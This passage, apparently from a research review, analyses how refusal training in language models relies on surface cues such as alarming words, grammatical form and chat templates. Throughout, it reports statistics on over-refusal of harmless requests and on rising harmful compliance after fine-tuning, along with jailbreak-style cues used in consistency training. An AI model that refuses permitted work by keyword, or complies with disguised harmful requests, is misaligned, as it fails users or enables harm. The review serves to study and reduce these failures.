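Style augmentation is meant to reduce compliance with harmful requests. It doesn't reduce refusals of harmless requests with alarming words, because refusal is still the correct response to nine in ten of the examples with such words. It can also cause new over-refusal if the model can't yet detect harm in plain wording, because the model can then fit the added examples only by refusing plainly worded requests more often, including harmless ones.

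Contrast data are meant to reduce over-refusal, but training on them can make a model comply with more harmful requests. If the model can't distinguish harmful requests with alarming wording from harmless ones, it can only learn to refuse fewer of both.

Even with both additions, wording still predicts the answer, because most harmless requests are plain. Half of the harmful requests now have alarming wording, so wording would be independent of the answer only if half of the harmless requests had it too. That would take 890 alarming harmless examples instead of 90. Developers may not need that many, since a modest number of exceptions can give a rule based on wording a high training loss.

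### Safety examples in several grammatical forms

The retraining experiment by Klerings and colleagues most closely resembles Stylized-ImageNet. After training on safety examples worded only as commands, Llama 3.1 8B had a harmful compliance rate of 85 per cent on requests in one other grammatical form. The researchers then trained another copy of the pretrained model on safety examples in several grammatical forms, which Llama 3.3 70B had written from the original commands. The table shows how often each copy complied within ten tries.

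| Form of the test request | No safety examples (%) | Commands only (%) | Several forms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 38 | 0 | 23 |
| Statement | 27 | 5 | 7 |
| Question in the past tense | 86 | 58 | 10 |
| Form with the highest rate in the first two columns | 90 | 85 | 8 |
| Average of all eight forms | 66 | 41 | 12 |

Training on safety examples with varied wording removed most of the gap between forms, and general ability stayed about the same. On three of four standard tests, the model scored slightly higher than the one trained only on commands, and on the fourth it scored less than a point lower.

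But the model now complied with 23 per cent of plain commands, up from zero. Klerings and colleagues suggest that this happened because the ordinary training examples were still mostly commands, so the model learned to follow commands, and because fewer of the safety examples were commands than before.

The independence condition leads to the same prediction. If the safety examples were spread evenly over eight forms, about 12 per cent of them would be commands, compared with 73 per cent of the ordinary examples in Tulu-3's first-stage data, the source of the training examples. Commands would then be about six times as common among ordinary examples as among safety examples, so a model that used form as a cue would learn to answer commands. Giving the safety examples the same mix of forms as the ordinary ones might avoid this, but the experiment did not test this.

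The results also don't show whether the retrained models refuse too many benign requests. The researchers had already cut the share of safety examples from 10 per cent to 1 per cent because this kind of training made the model refuse too much. They had benign requests in all eight forms, but for the retrained models they reported only compliance with harmful requests and general ability. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the models refusing more requests outside the command form, whether harmful or benign.

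The rewriting may also have introduced a bias. Llama 3.3 sometimes refused to reword a safety example, and the researchers dropped the example after five failed attempts. The examples a safety-trained model refuses to reword are probably the most openly harmful ones, so the varied set may have been milder than the original.

Training on changed answers instead of changed requests helped much less. One existing method trains a model to refuse even after it has started a harmful answer. In Gemma-2 9B, this method reduced the gap between commands and the worst form only from 25 to 19 points.

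### Matching the style of other training data

Companies often fine-tune a finished chat model (train it further) on their own examples, which may all share one style. *When Style Breaks Safety* studies how this affects refusal and proposes a defence called SafeStyle.

The researchers first looked at requests from seven public safety tests. Many include a phrase about the form of the answer, such as "create a list of". They used GPT-4o to remove these phrases from 2,134 harmful requests, leaving only the harmful subject. Of 36 models, 32 complied more often with the full requests than with the shortened ones.

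This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of style. In some of the published examples, the removed words asked for detailed instructions or a script, and what was left did not clearly ask for anything. The researchers also added six fixed styles to 50 of the shortened requests. Average compliance across the models rose by 1.5 to 29 points, depending on the style, but here too the added words helped turn a bare phrase into a request.

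The fine-tuning experiments are more informative because they control the training data. When the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 harmless instructions that all asked for a list, its compliance with harmful requests rose in every style they tested, most sharply when those requests also asked for a list. Training on poem requests produced the same pattern. The model had apparently learned to associate the style with answering. Compliance with harmful list requests rose even when they shared no phrase with the training data, so the model had learned more than a fixed string of words.

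SafeStyle adds 50 safety examples in the same style as the fine-tuning data. Harmful and harmless examples now share a style, so the style no longer predicts the answer. For a dataset with many styles, GPT-4o first extracts the style phrases. SafeStyle then samples ten common word pairs from these phrases, and GPT-4o works one or more pairs into each safety example.

The table shows how much fine-tuning on 10,000 examples changed Llama 3.1 8B's harmful compliance rate, in percentage points, for five of the six styles tested. The harmful test requests had the same style as the fine-tuning data.

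| Style | No safety examples | Safety examples in their original styles | Safety examples in the matching style |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | +28.0 | −3.2 | −3.6 |
| Poem | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 |
| News story | +34.2 | +4.5 | −8.2 |
| Legal document | +56.7 | +9.6 | −8.6 |
| Code | +36.0 | −1.7 | −8.4 |

Ordinary safety examples prevented most of the rise in harmful compliance in four of the five styles. Matching the examples' style to the fine-tuning data added almost nothing for lists, but for poems it turned a large rise into a small fall. Across three models and eight fine-tuning sets, including two real ones, SafeStyle had the lowest harmful compliance of seven approaches in 23 of 24 cases. The models also learned the intended style about as well as with the other defences. Adding more safety examples reduced harmful compliance further but made ordinary answers somewhat worse.

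The benefit of matching seems to be mostly limited to requests in the matched style. In models fine-tuned on news stories or legal documents, matched examples reduced compliance with the original, unstyled harmful requests by less than half a point more than ordinary safety examples did. The study tested helpfulness on everyday instructions, which contain few alarming words, so it provides little evidence about over-refusal.

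### Harmless requests built from sensitive words

*DeShortcut-Align* uses contrast data to reduce over-refusal and adds a separate step against dependence on the chat template. It starts by finding the words in a harmful request that most affect the model's refusal. The researchers take a refusal that the model has produced and replace each token of the request in turn with a neutral mask. They then measure how much the probability of that same refusal changes:

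sensitivity = | average of (log p with the token masked − log p with the token present) |

Here p is the probability of each token in the refusal, and the average is over all of its tokens. The researchers keep the model's reasoning before the refusal fixed, so the score reflects only the final decision. They calculate the score with the full template, with part of it and with none of it, then average the three results. Because the formula takes the absolute value, a word that discourages refusal can score as high as one that encourages it.

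GPT-4o then writes a harmless request around the highest-scoring tokens, at most 15 and never more than half of the original request, and DeepSeek-R1 writes a helpful answer to it. A human expert judged 98.7 per cent of the checked requests harmless. In reinforcement learning, the 7B model trained on 400 harmful requests and 220 of these harmless ones, with a reward for refusing the harmful requests and helping with the harmless ones.

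To make the model rely less on the template, the researchers run it a second time on a harmful request and block its attention to the template tokens. They penalise the model if the safe answer becomes unlikely when those tokens are blocked. This is a kind of consistency training, which teaches a model to respond the same way with and without an irrelevant cue. In reinforcement learning, the penalty applies only to answers that a judge has already rated as safe, so the model doesn't learn to repeat unsafe ones.

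For the 7B model, average over-refusal on three tests fell from 74.33 to 31.00 per cent. The average defence rate, the share of harmful requests that the model handled safely, fell from 99.91 to 97.07 per cent. In ablations, the researchers left out one part at a time to measure its contribution.

| Reinforcement learning, 7B model | Over-refusal (%) | Defence rate (%) | Defence lost without the template (points) |
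|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.3 | 99.9 | 6.5 |
| Contrast data only | 28.7 | 98.4 | 12.9 |
| Template masking only | 70.0 | 99.3 | 2.6 |
| Both | 31.0 | 97.1 | 3.6 |

Contrast data account for nearly all of the fall in over-refusal, but on their own they doubled the model's dependence on the template. Once vocabulary became an unreliable cue, the model seems to have relied more on the template, which still predicted the right answer. Dependence on the template rose less, from 12.8 to 14.4 points, when the model was trained by imitation instead of rewards. Developers who address only vocabulary could therefore create a new weakness that an ordinary over-refusal test would miss.

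In the imitation version, contrast data built from randomly chosen words gave almost two thirds of the reduction in over-refusal that the highest-scoring words gave. Over-refusal fell from 48.7 to 35.3 per cent with random words and to 28.0 per cent with the highest-scoring words. Random words also caused a larger loss of safety, with a defence rate of 80.2 per cent, against 85.9 per cent for the highest-scoring words. These comparisons don't include a version with the same number of everyday harmless requests, which would show how much the sensitive words matter.

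### Better judgement or less caution

Harmful compliance in the 7B model rose from 0.1 to 2.9 per cent as over-refusal fell. The 14B model and Qwen3-4B also became less safe, by an average of 4.5 and 1.3 points respectively. A model that had merely become less cautious would show the same pattern.

Signal detection theory offers a rough check:

d′ = z(refusal rate for harmful requests) − z(refusal rate for harmless requests)

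The function z converts a rate into a position on a standard normal curve. Under the theory's usual assumptions, d′ stays constant if only the threshold for refusing moves, and rises if the model gets better at separating the two groups. If we use the defence rate as the refusal rate for harmful requests, d′ falls from about 2.5 to 2.4 in the 7B model and from 2.8 to 2.5 in the 14B model, and stays at 3.0 in Qwen3-4B. By this measure, none of the three models got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. But these figures are fragile. The standard 7B model mishandled only one harmful request in the three tests, and a second failure would have lowered its d′ from about 2.5 to about 2.3.

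Other results are more favourable to the method. On the 150 contrast pairs that exposed the standard model's over-refusal, retraining cut the share of harmless requests that the model refused or hedged on from 94.7 to 32.7 per cent, and lowered its defence rate by less than a percentage point. This raised d′ from 0.6 to 2.5. However, the harmless requests in those pairs came from the same procedure as the training data, so the model had been trained on very similar requests.

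The researchers also repeated the imitation version three times on Qwen3-1.7B with different random seeds. Over-refusal fell from 34.1 to 27.9 per cent on average, a real but modest improvement, while the defence rate stayed at about 85 per cent. The retrained 7B model's defence rate was 97.7 per cent against three automated methods that search for wordings a model will accept, compared with 92.7 per cent for standard reinforcement learning. This suggests that the retraining did not simply make the model less cautious, which should have lowered its defence rate.

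### Giving reasons without a refusal sentence

Kim and Kim varied the answers while keeping the requests the same. Most refusals in their source data consist of a stock sentence declining to help, followed by reasons. They fine-tuned pretrained models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, and prepared several versions of the safety answers. The answers in the reasons-only version explain why the act is illegal or dangerous but omit the sentence declining to help.

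The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B properly answered XSTest's safe prompts and how often it complied with two sets of harmful requests.

| Safety answers in training | Safe prompts answered (%) | AdvBench compliance (%) | MaliciousInstruct compliance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reasons | 39 | 2 | 2 |
| Stock refusal only | 48 | 3 | 2 |
| Reasons, then stock refusal | 60 | 2 | 4 |
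| One of 15 refusals, then reasons | 55 | 2 | 2 |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reasons | 44 | 2 | 4 |
| Reasons only | 71 | 2 | 6 |
| Reasons that name the requested act | 80 | 4 | 5 |

Removing the refusal sentence nearly doubled the share of safe prompts that the model answered and slightly increased harmful compliance on one of the two sets. Three other models, from the Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families, improved by 24 to 28 points.

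Starting every safety answer with "Thank you for asking!" caused almost as much over-refusal as starting with the stock sentence, though the phrase has nothing to do with refusal. The cause seems to be that every safety answer begins the same way. A fixed opening is easy to learn, and a single alarming word can be enough to predict it. Reasons vary with the request, so the model has to use more of the request to produce them, especially when they name the act. Using 15 different refusals reduced over-refusal for the same reason, but less than removing the refusals did.

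Most of the advantage remained when Kim and Kim cut the reasons to one sentence, about as long as the stock refusal, so answer length can't be the main cause. The advantage also held with up to 2,048 safety examples and in models of up to 72 billion parameters. On four collections that include requests worded to get past refusals, harmful compliance averaged 20 per cent in models trained on reasons alone and 21 per cent in models trained on reasons plus the stock refusal. Even the best version failed to answer a fifth of XSTest's safe prompts properly, far more than current commercial assistants refuse. The experiment identifies one cause of over-refusal in lightly trained models, and developers who already train on varied, explanatory answers may gain little from it.

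### How close these methods come to Stylized-ImageNet

| Training data | Range of surfaces | Correct answer after the change | Share of the training data | Final stage on ordinary data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stylized-ImageNet | 79,434 paintings | Same, since outlines mostly survive | All images, or mixed with ordinary ones | In the most accurate version |
| Klerings and colleagues | Eight grammatical forms | Meant to be the same | About 1% | None |
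| *When Style Breaks Safety* | One style, or ten common word pairs | Meant to be the same | 50 examples added to 10,000 or more | None |
| *DeShortcut-Align* | Up to 15 tokens from each harmful request | Reversed on purpose | 33–39% | None |
| Kim and Kim | Requests unchanged, answers edited | Still a safe answer | 20% | None |

The most obvious difference is the range of styles. A network can't memorise tens of thousands of painting styles, so it has to find something that stays the same across all of them. A model could learn eight grammatical forms separately. Klerings and colleagues also tested their model on the forms it had trained on, using requests reworded by the same language model that had reworded the training requests. Testing on a form left out of training would show whether the model had learned to look past grammar. Geirhos and Michaelis were more careful here, using two style-transfer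 methods.

Preserving the correct answer is harder with text than with images, because rewording can change what a request asks for. If developers keep the refusal label on a request that has become harmless, they teach the model to over-refuse. None of the style-augmentation studies had people check whether the reworded training requests were still as harmful as the originals. Contrast data need a check that the request has become harmless, and *DeShortcut-Align* reports one.

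The mixing ratios are hard to compare because repainting changed the whole image collection, while the refusal studies changed a small part of their training data. For refusal, how closely the safety examples match the rest of the training data may matter more than how many there are. SafeStyle was effective with 50 safety examples in a matching style, whereas training on varied safety examples alongside ordinary data full of commands made responses to plain commands less safe.

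No refusal study copied the last step of the image experiment, the further training on ordinary photographs that produced Shape-ResNet. Copying it directly would be risky because fine-tuning on harmless instructions made models comply with more harmful requests in every style that *When Style Breaks Safety* tested. A final stage of ordinary examples could therefore undo earlier safety training. Developers would probably have to include some safety examples in that stage, written in the same styles as the ordinary ones.

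## Whether such training changes what the model relies on

A model trained on varied wording can make fewer mistakes without basing its refusals more on harm. Vision researchers also had to distinguish better performance from a change in what a model relies on. Training on repainted photographs raised networks' shape bias and also made them better at recognising noisy or distorted pictures, and many researchers assumed that the first change had caused the second.

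### Shape bias as a by-product

Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues tested that assumption in *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?* (2021), using pictures that kept an object's shape but had no painted style. They used an edge detector to turn photographs from 20 ImageNet classes into black-and-white outline drawings. They trained copies of a small network, ResNet18, on different altered pictures, first alone and then together with ordinary photographs. Every copy classified about 87 per cent of ordinary photographs correctly.

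The table shows how many of 100 conflict images each copy labelled by shape and how many by texture, along with its accuracy across 15 kinds of image corruption.

| Altered pictures in training | Shape answers | Texture answers | Accuracy on corrupted images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 64.7 |
| Repainted photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6 |
| Outlines | 46 | 15 | 62.0 |
| Repainted outlines | 55 | 6 | 71.8 |
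| Outlines first, then repainted photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6 |
| Repainted outlines blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0 |

Training on outlines quadrupled the number of shape answers but slightly lowered accuracy on corrupted images. Training on the blended pictures, which kept much of the original texture, gave the best accuracy and the smallest rise in shape answers. Mummadi and colleagues concluded that repainting helps because it is a strong form of data augmentation, and that the extra shape bias is mostly a by-product.

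The ranking of the networks depends on counting shape answers rather than using the usual ratio. By that ratio, the network trained on repainted photographs has the highest shape bias, at 94 per cent, because it gave only two texture answers. The outline network scores 75 per cent and the blended one 63. The conclusion still holds under the ratio, since the outline network has three times the shape bias of the ordinary network and is no more robust to corruption.

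The outline drawings also counted for only a hundredth as much as the photographs in the second stage of training, because a larger weight reduced accuracy on photographs. Repainted photographs counted in full. This difference in weight cannot explain the result in the fifth row, where the second stage used repainted photographs at full weight and accuracy on corrupted images was still 6 points below the second row. The comparison gave the same result with 200 classes and in three other network designs.

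In *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness*, Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila (2024) trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes 39 times, each time adding one kind of altered image, and tested it on 17 sets of changed images. Networks with more shape bias tended to do better on the five sets that changed an image's style and worse on the twelve that added noise, blur or similar damage. The link between shape bias and the style results is partly built in, because one of the five style sets is the set of conflict images used to measure shape bias. Darkening the training images helped most overall. Moving the object sideways also helped, probably because most ImageNet objects sit in the middle of the image.

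Safety training on varied wording could work the same way. A model might refuse more reliably simply because it has learned from a wider range of prompts, without relying more on whether a request is harmful.

Mummadi and colleagues also report a more encouraging result. They started with the network trained on ordinary photographs and retrained only its normalisation layers, which rescale the network's features, on repainted photographs. They kept the filters that detect the features fixed. Shape answers rose from 63 to 130 on a set of 400 conflict images, and texture answers fell from 39 to 13 on the set of 100. The network evidently already had usable shape features but gave them little weight, which agrees with the results from Hermann and colleagues' probes. If a language model already represents harm, a little training might likewise make its refusals depend more on harm.

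### Weakening a cue through the architecture

Researchers can also change how a network uses texture without changing its training pictures. Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, changed the max-pooling step, which keeps only the largest value from each small neighbourhood of a feature map. They spaced out the points in each neighbourhood to cover a wider area, froze the network's filters, and trained only the final classification layer.

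Accuracy rose by 1.7 points on traffic signs and 0.5 on silhouettes, but fell by 12.8 on dog breeds, which often differ in their coats, and by 3.7 on pictures of textures. Sawada and colleagues interpret this as a shift towards shape, but they did not run a conflict test. A network that had merely lost fine detail would also confuse dog breeds, and accuracy fell by 0.9 points on sketches, which contain little except shape. Results from a network trained from the start with more widely spaced filters fit their interpretation better, because it gained 3.1 points on sketches and lost 26.5 on dog breeds.

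Weakening one cue therefore doesn't guarantee that a network makes better use of another. For example, when Tasawong and colleagues subtracted the influence of keywords from a guard model, it caught fewer harmful prompts.

### Training a model to respond the same way

Style augmentation trains a model on many wordings, which can teach it only indirectly to ignore the differences between them. Consistency training makes this an explicit goal. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) compared two versions in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. Both use pairs of prompts that differ only in an added cue, such as a user's opinion about the right answer or text meant to get a model past a refusal.

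In the output version, the model first answers the prompt without the cue. The researchers then fine-tune it to give the same answer when the cue is present. Because the model supplies its own answers, nobody has to write new ones when the developer's rules change.

The activation version ignores the answer and trains the model's internal state:

loss = average of ‖activation with the cue − original activation without the cue‖²

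The average covers all layers and the text that ends both prompts. The "original" activations come from the model before training and stay fixed. Irpan and colleagues first checked that matching activations could work. When they copied the activations for the plain prompt into Gemma 2 2B as it processed the prompt with the cue, the model resisted a user's wrong suggestion 86 per cent of the time, up from 49 per cent.

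They then trained Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in separate runs for wrong suggestions and harmful requests. All figures in the table are percentages of test prompts.

| Measure | Before training | Output version | Activation version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisted a wrong suggestion | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 |
| Correct answers without a suggestion | 90.3 | 89.1 | 87.8 |
| Harmful compliance, ClearHarm | 67.8 | 2.9 | 52.2 |
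| Harmful compliance, WildGuardTest | 47.2 | 8.4 | 24.0 |
| Harmless requests answered, XSTest | 89.5 | 77.9 | 81.4 |
| Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | 98.1 | 73.1 | 95.2 |

The output version almost eliminated harmful compliance on ClearHarm, but the model also stopped answering a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts. A likely reason is that every training example paired added text with a refusal, because Irpan and colleagues kept only requests that the model refused in plain form but answered when the text was added. A model could fit these examples by refusing any prompt that looked disguised, which would replace one surface cue with another.

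The choice of test sets affects how well such a model appears to do. The ClearHarm prompts had added text and the XSTest prompts did not, so a model could score well on that pair by refusing every disguised prompt. WildGuardTest and WildJailbreak are a fairer pair because both contain disguised prompts, harmful in one and harmless in the other. On this pair, d′, which measures how well a model separates the two groups, is about 2.1 for the original model, 2.0 for the output version and 2.4 for the activation version. These values are imprecise because the original model refused only two of the 105 harmless prompts, but they suggest that the output version mainly made the model more cautious.

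Irpan and colleagues report that other settings of the output version gave smaller safety gains but also smaller losses in helpfulness. They also expect adding harmless examples to reduce the over-refusal. Those examples would need the same kind of added text as the harmful ones, or that text would still predict refusal.

### Right hints and wrong hints

Irpan and colleagues tested only wrong suggestions, so a model that ignored every suggestion would do well, even though some are worth following. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested correct suggestions in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*.

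They trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B with four kinds of consistency training, all using the same 1,213 multiple-choice questions, each of which began with a hint suggesting an answer. Two kinds were the output and activation versions. A third matched the model's attention patterns, and the fourth used reinforcement learning to make the model choose the hinted option about as often with the hint as without it. All four made the models follow wrong hints of this kind less often.

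The researchers then took questions that a model got wrong without a hint and added a hint naming either the correct answer or a different wrong answer. Before training, the models followed each kind of hint on more than half of these questions. After training, they followed both kinds less often, by about the same amount. On average, the drop for correct hints was between 2 points smaller and 7 points larger than the drop for wrong hints, depending on the method.

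The task itself partly explains this. A model can keep following correct hints only if it can distinguish them from incorrect ones, which is hard on questions it has just got wrong. The hints in the training data were also right only 20 per cent of the time, no better than picking one of four options at random, so relying on them offered little benefit.

Better training targets didn't solve the problem, however. When Gupta and colleagues adjusted the output version to account for whether the hint was correct, the whole effect mostly became weaker. They point to a possible way forward in another study, which used reinforcement learning, made half of the hints correct, and rewarded the model for correct answers instead of consistent ones. Those models still performed well when the hint was right.

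The effect also depended on where the hint appeared. When the hint was at the end of the prompt, the activation and attention versions removed less than a tenth of the hint's influence in either model, and Llama trained with the output version followed wrong hints more often than before. The reinforcement learning version kept much more of its effect in Llama. Training the output version with hints in four positions made it work for hints at the end too, but in Llama this halved its effect on hints at the start.

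Some of the improvement did not depend on learning to ignore hints. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on its own answers to the same questions with the hints removed, and this alone achieved two thirds of the output version's reduction in hint-following on the main test. In Llama, the same training increased hint-following. As with repainted photographs, a control that omits the feature meant to help can produce much of the benefit.

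### The same attention heads

Gupta and colleagues also looked for changes inside the models. Earlier work had identified a few attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) that carry a hint's influence to the answer. When the researchers reset these heads in the trained models to their values for the prompt without the hint, between 60 and 91 per cent of the remaining errors disappeared. Resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12 per cent. This suggests that the hint still influenced the trained models' answers through the same heads.

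The remaining errors are the ones that training failed to fix, so it is not surprising that they still arise the same way as before. Most of them also involved kinds of hint that the training had not included. The result shows that the route still exists, but not how the model handles the hints it now resists. For the activation and attention versions, most of the change seems to lie in earlier layers. In Gemma, the heads that pick up the hint attended to it about a fifth less on questions that these versions had fixed.

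The researchers then trained the models briefly on ordinary harmless instructions, and hint-following rose again. It also rose in the models that had not received consistency training. After subtracting that rise, the researchers found no clear sign that the effect of consistency training had worn off in Gemma.

### When wording should make a difference

These experiments used small models, multiple-choice questions and a single kind of hint in training, so the numbers don't apply to refusal. The lack of selectivity probably matters more for refusal, because some wording is useful evidence of what a user intends.

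Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe two relationships that developers might want between a model's answers:

- Invariance: changing the prompt leaves the answer the same.
- Equivariance: changing the prompt changes the answer in a corresponding way.

A model's response should stay the same when a word is replaced with a true synonym, but change accordingly when the purpose of the request changes from harmless to harmful. Consistency training teaches only the first behavior, so developers have to decide beforehand which parts of a prompt the model should ignore.

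Training a model to ignore the wrong feature can do harm. In the earlier invented example, 89 of 10,000 requests contained a phrase about avoiding detection, and 40 of those were harmful. Suppose again that helping with a harmful request is ten times as bad as refusing a harmless one, and count each harmless refusal as one penalty point. Refusing all 89 requests gives 49 points. A model trained to ignore the phrase might answer all 89, which gives 400. The chat template is a much safer target for consistency training because it contains no information about the user.

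The method also assumes that the model responds well to the plain prompt. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, deliberately gave open models one of four faults, then applied seven kinds of consistency training. Some models learned a fault close to a wording shortcut from restaurant reviews in which certain words went with certain ratings, and the test reversed the link. Consistency training had almost no systematic effect on this fault. Other models learned to agree with users' wrong answers from training examples that only confirmed correct ones. Every method made this fault worse more often than better.

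A model that refuses plain requests because of alarming words could therefore learn to refuse them just as consistently, for the same reason, when text is added. Irpan and colleagues partly guarded against bad starting behaviour by keeping only harmful requests that the model already refused. But this filter checks only whether the model refused, so it would also keep harmful requests that the model refused because of an alarming word.

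### When one shortcut replaces another

Training can also remove one surface cue and leave the model relying on another. In the 7B model, for example, *DeShortcut-Align* found that contrast data doubled dependence on the chat template. The paper also tracked dependence on the template during reinforcement learning with its full method. Dependence grew at first, when the contrast data were in use but the penalty for relying on the template was not. It fell after the penalty was turned on at the start of the second epoch, and ended more than 40 per cent below the standard method's level.

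The early growth in dependence on the template is weak evidence that the model swapped one cue for the other, because this dependence also grew at the start of standard training. The comparison of finished models is better evidence, but one test accounts for most of the difference. The table shows how many points each model's safety score fell without the template.

| Test | Standard training | With contrast data only |
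|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 2.8 | 7.2 |
| StrongReject | 6.8 | 21.1 |
| WildChat | 10.0 | 10.5 |

The change was negligible on WildChat, a set of real conversations. The StrongReject prompts had gone through two automated methods for getting past refusals, so the template may matter most when a request is disguised. These figures come from one training run of each kind. The shift between cues is plausible and worth testing for, but its size is uncertain.

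The researchers argue that their full method did not create further shortcuts, because the model also resisted three different kinds of automated attack. This is useful evidence about harmful compliance but less informative about shortcuts that cause over-refusal, since a model that refused every unusual prompt would also resist all three. A similar trade-off may have occurred when Klerings and colleagues varied the grammar of their safety examples and compliance with plain commands rose.

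### Teaching the reasons first

Another approach is to teach a model the reasons behind its rules before safety training begins. Model Spec Midtraining, a 2026 proposal, would do this so that later examples of refusal build on an existing understanding.

There is a plausible case for this order. The small classifier described earlier relied more on the word cue than on harm because the word cue was easier to detect. If earlier training makes harm easier to detect, the weight on harm should grow faster, and fewer refusals should depend on words. Kim and Kim's results are consistent with this, since models that learned to give reasons refused fewer harmless prompts than models that learned a stock sentence.

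A model that can state a rule's purpose may not apply the rule for that purpose. Training on the later refusal examples would still reward any cue that predicts the right answer. A fair test would train two models on identical safety examples, after first teaching one the reasons and giving the other the same amount of unrelated text. The model that learned the reasons should then do better on requests where judging by harm and judging by wording give different answers.

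### What would show a real change

Lower compliance with harmful requests across many wordings is not enough to show that training changed what the model relies on. The invented refusal percentages below start from the earlier two-by-two table and show two possible results of training.

| Request | Before training | Only more cautious | Relies more on harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, alarming wording | 95 | 99 | 95 |
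| Harmful, plain wording | 75 | 94 | 93 |
| Benign, alarming wording | 40 | 77 | 12 |
| Benign, plain wording | 5 | 21 | 5 |

In the "only more cautious" column, training has multiplied the odds of refusal by five for every request, so alarming wording still multiplies the odds by the same factor as before. Yet the gap in refusal rates between the two wordings shrinks from 20 points to 5 among harmful requests and grows from 35 points to 56 among benign ones. Researchers who tested only harmful requests would wrongly report that the model had stopped relying on wording.

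In the last column, both gaps nearly close and the model still distinguishes harmful from benign requests. This pattern would be good evidence that training changed what the model relies on if human raters had judged the two wordings of each request to be equally harmful and equally suggestive of a bad purpose. The pattern should also appear with kinds of wording that the training left out. The model should still respond to wording that does carry information about purpose.

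The trained model should be compared with both the original and a second model trained on the same number of examples on the same topics, but with the usual link between wording and harm left in place. Without that second model, the benefit could come from extra training alone, as much of it did for Gemma. Researchers should also remove the template and move the decisive words to other parts of the prompt, to check that the model has not become more dependent on those cues.

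Researchers could also repeat Reblitz-Richardson's test, which copied moral information between matched requests, on open-weight models. If training made refusal depend more on harm, copying the moral information should affect refusal more than it did before training, and copying the activations that distinguish alarming from plain wording should affect it less.
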